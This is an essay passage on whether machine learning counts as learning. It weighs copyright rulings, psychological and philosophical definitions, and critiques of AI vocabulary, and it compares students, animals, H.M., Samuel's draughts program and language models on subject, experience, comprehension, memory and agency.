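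The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Protected headnotes and a competing product are grounds that don't depend on any of the five conditions. A law student who copied thousands of headnotes to set up a rival service would face much the same legal trouble, however much law the student had learned in the process.

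Two European courts had made memory the central issue. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The judges concluded that the models contained the lyrics, and that this was itself a form of copying.

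The same month, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Getty Images said was trained on its photographs. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs and only reflected patterns learned from them. Both rulings were first-instance decisions concerning different models and laws, so they don't necessarily conflict. They do distinguish two things a learner can retain, a particular wording and a general ability.

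The law does not need to separate them in this way for people. A singer who knows the same German songs by heart has retained the words at least as well as ChatGPT, but nobody treats the singer's brain as an unauthorized copy. The singer needs permission only for certain uses of the songs, such as recording them.

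## Whether the conditions can be separated to describe machines

The courts in Munich and London decided their cases by asking what a model had retained, and neither had to decide whether it had learned. People who describe machines for other purposes could likewise say which of the five conditions a machine meets rather than argue over the verb. Most proposals for handling the word "learn" instead drop some of the conditions, require all of them, or replace the word.

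### Learning as an effect of regularities

The simplest textbook definition describes learning as a change in behaviour that results from experience. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, point out that this is too broad. Someone who jumps at an unexpected bang behaves differently because of an experience, but the jump isn't learning. Many psychologists therefore define learning as a change inside the organism, such as a new association in memory. De Houwer and colleagues object that nobody knows exactly what changes or how to detect it, so researchers still have to rely on observing behaviour.

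On their own definition, an organism learns when its behaviour changes because of a regularity in its environment. "Behaviour" covers every observable response, from pressing a lever to electrical activity in the brain, and even conscious thought, which only the organism can observe. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a repeated sound, a light paired with food, or a lever press followed by food. The definition doesn't specify how the regularity causes the change.

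The claim that something has learned is then a hypothesis about causes, which an experiment can test. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and after some months they stop. This is learning if the repeated touching caused the change, but not if their brains would have matured in the same way without it. A dog may salivate at a light that always comes before food. To find out whether the pairing is responsible, a researcher can give another dog as many lights and as much food without pairing them.

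The definition doesn't mention consciousness, understanding or trying, and unlike Mitchell's formula, it doesn't require improvement. The rats that became worse at learning about a smell after being exposed to it under propofol could therefore count as having learned something about it.

It also covers Tolman and Honzik's rats, up to a point. A cause in this sense can come long before its effect, so ten days of wandering in the maze can explain a good run on the twelfth. But De Houwer and colleagues accept that nobody can say learning has taken place until behaviour has changed at least once. That is a reasonable rule about evidence, but it seems wrong as an account of the rats, because they would have known much of the maze even if the experiment had ended on the tenth day.

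Being told something is a harder case for the definition. "A light will be followed by a shock" and "A light will not be followed by a shock" both pair the words "light" and "shock", yet only the first makes a listener nervous. De Houwer and colleagues reply that a listener's earlier learning of language changes the effect of the sentence, though they admit that it isn't yet certain which earlier experiences do this. With this reply, the definition also covers a commuter who hears that the bridge is shut. But the commuter's understanding of the sentence explains the change, so the explanation still needs comprehension, which the definition left out.

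### From organisms to systems

De Houwer and colleagues keep part of the ordinary concept of learning by using the word "organism" in their definition. They limit behaviour to the responses of a living organism, which excludes machines. They also contrast learning, in which an individual adapts during its lifetime, with evolution, in which a species adapts over generations. The definition therefore still requires a subject that lasts from the regularity to the changed behaviour. This excludes the bacteria that became resistant to a drug, but it is unclear whether the definition covers slime moulds that fuse or cells that divide.

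Ten years later, De Houwer and Hughes replaced "organism" with "system" in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (2023). *Machine Psychology* (2024) explains that they also replaced "response" with "state transition", such as a rat's change from exploring its cage to pressing a lever. According to Lab Manager, a system can be part of an organism, such as the spinal cord, or a whole community. This resolves the puzzle of Horridge's headless insects, because the nerve cord can be the system that learned.

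The wider definition also distinguishes learning from programming a system or damaging it, which is an advantage when describing machines. Under this definition, as under Mitchell's formula, a fraud detector has learned if it reached its weights by correcting its errors, but not if a programmer typed in the same weights.

The system must still be the same one before and after learning, and whoever applies the definition must now decide what counts as the system. For example, if a chatbot picks up a private code during a conversation, we can't say whether "the system" learned it until we specify whether that means the weights alone or the model together with the conversation.

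The more serious worry is that almost anything could count as learning. After a term's use, Egnor's reference book falls open at different pages because students regularly opened it there. *Cognition spaces* (2026) reports a similar worry that permissive definitions of "cognition" might include any responsive system. Researchers who study unusual kinds of intelligence answer that this should be tested by applying the tools of behavioural science to a new system and seeing whether they help. The book would probably fail this test, since the properties of paper and glue explain where it falls open as well as any theory of conditioning could.

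*The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (2023) makes the opposite complaint, that scientists call a process "learning" in animals and mere "adaptation" in slime moulds even when measurements show no difference between the two. De Houwer and Hughes would agree on practical grounds. "Definitions are tools at the service of better science," they write, in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. A definition can serve that purpose without matching everyday usage, as the botanist's definition of fruit does.

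Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning: One definition to rule them all?*, want a definition of learning that works across disciplines and doesn't conflict with everyday understanding. They think purely functional definitions do conflict with it, because most people take learning to involve storing something, whether or not behaviour changes. They propose that a system learns when processing information from its environment changes it, so that it could behave in new ways and would react differently to the same information. Someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently when told it again. Under this definition, the rats had learned by the tenth day, because what they could do had already changed.

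Lövdén and colleagues avoid the word "experience" because it suggests awareness, and they think few people would accept that computers experience anything. They concede that "information" has its own difficulties. Their claims about what most people think are largely their own impressions, although they cite Säljö's finding that people's answers varied.

A definition can leave out a condition but still depend on it under another name. In *A Theory of Machine Learning*, Kim and Kang (2024) reject theories that explain machine learning through knowledge or recognition, because their accounts of knowledge and recognition are circular. They propose that a machine learns a function when it succeeds in computing it. But they define success as being right most of the time and also "self-assured" of being right, which rules out lucky success. Self-assurance seems to require something like belief.

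### Higher and lower learning

Kodelja applies the ordinary word "learning" to machines, but ranks machine learning level with animal learning and the lower forms of human learning. Kodelja argues that a standard high enough to exclude machines, such as justified true belief, also excludes conditioning and much of what animals learn, yet almost nobody denies that animals learn. Kodelja also notes that critics of artificial intelligence have changed their standards before. They stopped treating a win at chess as a sign of intelligence after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

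The argument for including machines is good, but the ranking is outdated. Models that discover and prove theorems are above the level of a conditioned animal, at least in mathematics. But they can't simply be ranked higher, because a model that can prove a theorem may not retain a user's correction after the conversation ends, while a dog would remember being corrected. A ranking works only if learners who do better in one respect also do better in the others.

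### A family of cases

A philosopher who gives up the ladder can still hold that the cases belong together. *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (Vázquez Hernández, 2020) treats learning as what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept. His example was "game". Any two of chess, tennis and patience share some features, as relatives may share a nose or a way of walking, but no single feature is common to all games and makes them games.

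People learn to talk, to lie, to do algebra, to recite the numbers and to use the word "pain". Some of these depend heavily on memory and others on pretending, and the learner knows that a lesson is going on in only some of them. If someone objects that a learner always learns *something*, Vázquez Hernández replies that this is only a fact about the verb, after which we can ask "What?", and gives no information about learning.

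Vázquez Hernández then compares four cases by 19 features. Children learn the names of colours from a teacher, a musician learns an instrument alone, one program learns from labelled examples to predict students' grades, and another sorts footballers into groups by age and income without labels. No feature gets a full mark in all four cases. Memory comes closest, with a half mark for the children and full marks for the other three.

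This result depends on how Vázquez Hernández filled in the cells. The table treats acquiring an ability as irrelevant to both programs, although one becomes able to predict grades it hasn't seen and the other becomes able to place a new footballer in a group. If those two cells were marked "yes", all four cases would share a rather important feature. The table therefore can't prove that learning has no common core, though it does show how much the cases otherwise differ.

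Family resemblance alone also doesn't limit what counts as learning, since a shoe that moulds to a foot resembles a learner in some ways. Vázquez Hernández answers that a use of "learn" has to belong to a practice. An engineer who says "The model learned the pattern" reports something that other engineers can check and build on. This explains why the remark makes sense among engineers, but not what a newspaper reader should conclude from it.

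### "Machine learning" as a misnomer

On the strict view, machines don't learn, and "machine learning" is the wrong name for the field. Egnor's reasons for this view concerned minds, but Vázquez Hernández discusses a different basis for it in the work of Peter Hacker, who holds that psychological words apply only to beings that could show the right behaviour. A dog can behave as if it were happy or sorry, so it makes sense to call it happy or sorry. In 2020 a program that drew a line through a set of points did nothing that resembled a pupil's behaviour.

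The behavioural argument for the strict view has become weaker. Language models answer questions, apply a rule to new cases and correct a mistake when someone points it out, which is much of the evidence teachers use to judge pupils. They also produce sentences such as "I have learned that", although Vázquez Hernández took it as evident that machine learning models make no first-person use of mental words. Whether such a sentence expresses anything, as a student's would, is a separate question. But anyone who defends the strict view on the basis of behaviour now has to say which behaviour the models still lack.

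Vázquez Hernández replies to Hacker that people apply mental words even to things with no behaviour. They see sorrow in Michelangelo's statue of Mary holding the dead Christ without thinking that marble has a mind. This is true, but it gives little support for applying mental words to machines. The statue represents someone sorrowful, whereas an engineer who says that a model learned a pattern doesn't mean that the model portrays a learner.

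Vázquez Hernández's description of what people gain by learning is better material for the strict view. A person who learns becomes a participant in some human activity. A child who learns to count can use money and calendars, keep time in music and know her own age. Someone who learns to ski can join a team, teach a friend, or give it up because she doesn't enjoy it. The machine remains an instrument. IBM's program Watson Beat produced original music after engineers gave it data linking musical elements to emotions and genres, but its makers described it as a tool to help composers.

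If learning requires participation, very few machines learn, but much of what we call human and animal learning wouldn't count either. The two-year-old who picked up a Latin grace couldn't take part in a Latin conversation or in prayer, and H.M.'s skill at tracing a star in a mirror didn't let him take part in anything new. Participation explains why people care so much about learning to count or to ski, but the word "learn" doesn't seem to require it.

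### Changing the vocabulary

Reformers are less concerned with whether machines learn than with how the word affects people who use it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized what he called "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming a part of a program after the ability its author hopes it will have. A programmer who labels the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 implements part of understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have had a name like "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

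McDermott was writing for other programmers. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, thinks that words like "learning" are harmless among specialists but become dangerous when they spread to journalism and politics. An official who believes that a system really understands may let it decide who gets social benefits. A network would never get bored with its data or refuse to cooperate, and Rehak prefers to say that engineers *configure* it.

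In 2022 the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in its own work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who revived McDermott's phrase in 2021, pointed to the research field called "transfer learning", which studies how programs can apply what they have learned to new tasks. Mitchell argued that in people this ability is part of learning itself.

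"Configure" doesn't suggest boredom or ambition, but it is a poor substitute for "learn." A technician configures a router by typing in settings, so the word doesn't distinguish a fraud detector whose programmer typed in the weights from one that reached them through examples. That difference matters to the public because, if a trained system treats some applicants unfairly, investigators need to look at its examples as well as its instructions.

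There is also little evidence that the verb "learn" misleads people. Hearing it in Chen and colleagues' machine and tool videos did not lead viewers to attribute more of a mind to language models. People could still draw other false conclusions that a study of beliefs about minds wouldn't detect, such as that a chatbot will remember a correction.

A milder reform is to keep the word "learn" but flag it. Samuel put it in quotation marks in 1962, and Kodelja notes that some writers still do. Readers can see from the marks that something is different, but not what. "The assistant learned the code, for this conversation only" is more useful because the qualification identifies the condition that the machine meets only in part.

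### Healthy food and learning machines

A qualification like that assumes that "learned" already has a definite meaning when people say it of a machine. Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy" give a reason to doubt this. He observed that people call many things healthy because of their relation to one thing, health. A diet is healthy because it keeps a body healthy, and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of a healthy body. If there were no healthy bodies, nobody could explain what makes a diet healthy. A critic can likewise say that the full human case gives "learn" its meaning, and that machines "learn" only by some relation to that case. If so, nobody could explain what it means for a machine to learn by considering some of the five conditions apart from the human case.

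Samuel's wording fits this critic's view well, because nobody can apply it without first knowing what learning is in humans or animals. Mitchell, and De Houwer and Hughes, define learning without referring to either. But the critic can reply that a chemist could define healthy food by its nutrients, without mentioning bodies, and still not explain why people call it healthy.

Ordinary sentences are a better test of whether "learned" means the same thing for machines and people. "The salad and the runner are both healthy" sounds like a joke because it uses "healthy" in two senses at once. "The program and my nephew both learned to play draughts, and now they both beat me" sounds normal, which suggests that "learned" has the same sense for both. Comparisons also suggest this. Aristotle noted that nobody can say which is sharper, a pen, a wine or a musical note, because "sharp" means something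 different each time. But it makes sense to say that the program needed more games than the nephew did before it could win half its games against the same opponent.

Neither test is conclusive. A river can run faster than a boy, although rivers don't run as boys do, because the comparison is only of speed. The program and the nephew, who both learned draughts, share more than a measurable quantity. Each began by losing, faced positions, and came to choose better moves because of how earlier games had gone. That description applies to the program directly, not by analogy with the nephew.

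Vázquez Hernández calls the use of "learn" for machines "secondary" in Wittgenstein's sense, meaning that it isn't a metaphor, but only someone who already has the primary meaning can use the word this way. This is probably right about how people acquire the word, since children hear it said of people and pets long before they hear of neural networks. It doesn't follow that the machine use describes a relation to human or animal learning. People said that birds fly before there were aircraft, but an aircraft's flight doesn't consist in any relation to birds.

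The critic is right that a program's standard of success comes from people. Winning at draughts counts as success because people play draughts to win, and if engineers had rewarded the program for losing, it would have become good at losing. A hungry rat, by contrast, has its own use for food. But this makes the program depend on human purposes, not on human learning, and a pupil who studies for an examination also works to a standard that someone else has set.

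The objection holds for shoes that "learn" the shape of a foot, where the word is a joke or a comparison, but not for systems whose performance changes through correction. It is stronger for words like "understand" and "try" than for "learn", because it is much less clear what they would still mean without everything that reminds us of people.

### Seven learners compared

If "learn" can apply to machines in its own right, a description can address each condition separately. The table below does this for seven cases, each with a particular thing learned. "Unsettled" means that the evidence, or the meaning of the condition, doesn't yet allow an answer.

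| Learner and what it learns | Subject | Lived experience | Comprehension | Memory | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student: the factorial function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps it and remembers the lesson | Attends, practises and uses it |
| H.M.: tracing a star in a mirror | Yes | Yes | Grasps the task afresh each session | Keeps the skill, doesn't remember the practice | Tries, and uses the skill when asked |
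| A dog: salivating at a light that precedes food | Yes | Very probably | Unsettled | Keeps the response; whether it remembers the pairings is unsettled | Very little |
| Samuel's rote program: scores of draughts positions | Yes, the program with its store | Almost certainly not | None beyond matching positions | Keeps positions and scores exactly | Its moves affect what it stores; it doesn't try to learn |
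| A language model in basic training: facts and skills | Yes, the model as its weights change | Unsettled | Varies with the task; whether passing tests is enough is unsettled | Keeps much of it, with no dated record of the source | Doesn't choose its examples |
| The same model in one conversation: a private code | The model together with the conversation | Unsettled | Applies the rule to new words; whether that is enough is unsettled | Keeps it while the text remains in its input, source included | Uses the rule; whether it tries is unsettled |
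| An agent with a memory file: the name of a user's sister | The model, program and file together | Unsettled | Uses the name correctly; whether that is enough is unsettled | Keeps it until someone deletes the note | Selects what to save, under instructions |

The unsettled cells are unsettled for different reasons. Experiments could help settle the dog's case. De Houwer and colleagues describe a dispute about whether conditioning in people works through bare associations or through propositions, which are thoughts that can be true or false, such as "the light means food". An ingenious experiment might show whether a dog's response depends on anything like a proposition.

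More experiments might not settle whether a language model comprehends the private code. It can state the rule, apply it to new words and explain an error, so it passes the usual tests. People who still doubt that it understands would need to say what more is required. Whether it has lived experience is harder to settle, because there is no agreed test for that in a machine. The answer is firmer for Samuel's program only because almost no theory of consciousness would imply that a table of stored positions has experiences.

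The entries in the subject column depend more on what we choose to call "the agent" than on what we discover about the machine, because the facts are the same whether or not "the agent" includes the machine's file.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose a clinic switches from 10 mg to 5 mg tablets of a drug. On Monday morning a pharmacist tells a chatbot about the change. When asked about a patient who needs 20 mg a day, the chatbot now correctly answers "four tablets" instead of "two". It gets every other dose right that morning. On Tuesday a colleague opens a new conversation and asks about the same patient.

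If the pharmacist tells the colleague that the chatbot "learned" about the new tablets, the colleague may trust its answer of "two tablets" and give the patient half the dose. The pharmacist, told by a sceptic that the chatbot "doesn't learn", may needlessly check every answer on Monday for the old strength. Describing which conditions the chatbot met avoids both mistakes. It applied the correction to new cases and kept it while the conversation lasted, but changed nothing that other users share. If it has a memory file, the correction may carry over to the pharmacist's next conversation but perhaps not to the colleague's.

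The table also shows why learners can't be ranked on a single scale. H.M. kept what he learned for longer than the model may keep what it learns in a conversation, but only the model can point to where it learned something. Calling either one a "lower" learner would therefore misdescribe it.

A drawback of taking the conditions one at a time is that the same entry can cover very different things. Rehak argues that when people remember something they partly relive it and may alter it, whereas a computer retrieves an exact copy. This describes Samuel's stored positions and a line in a memory file fairly well, but it fits a model's weights much less well, since they usually keep no exact copy. "Keeps it" is true in each case, but it doesn't settle whether the words will come back unchanged.

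The conditions are not fully independent. Comprehension needs at least a little memory, because a learner that kept nothing from one moment to the next couldn't follow an explanation. Trying to learn needs a subject that tries. Every case in the table involves a subject of some kind that keeps what it learned for at least a while, but this is limited evidence that learning requires both, because the table includes only cases that people already tend to call learning.
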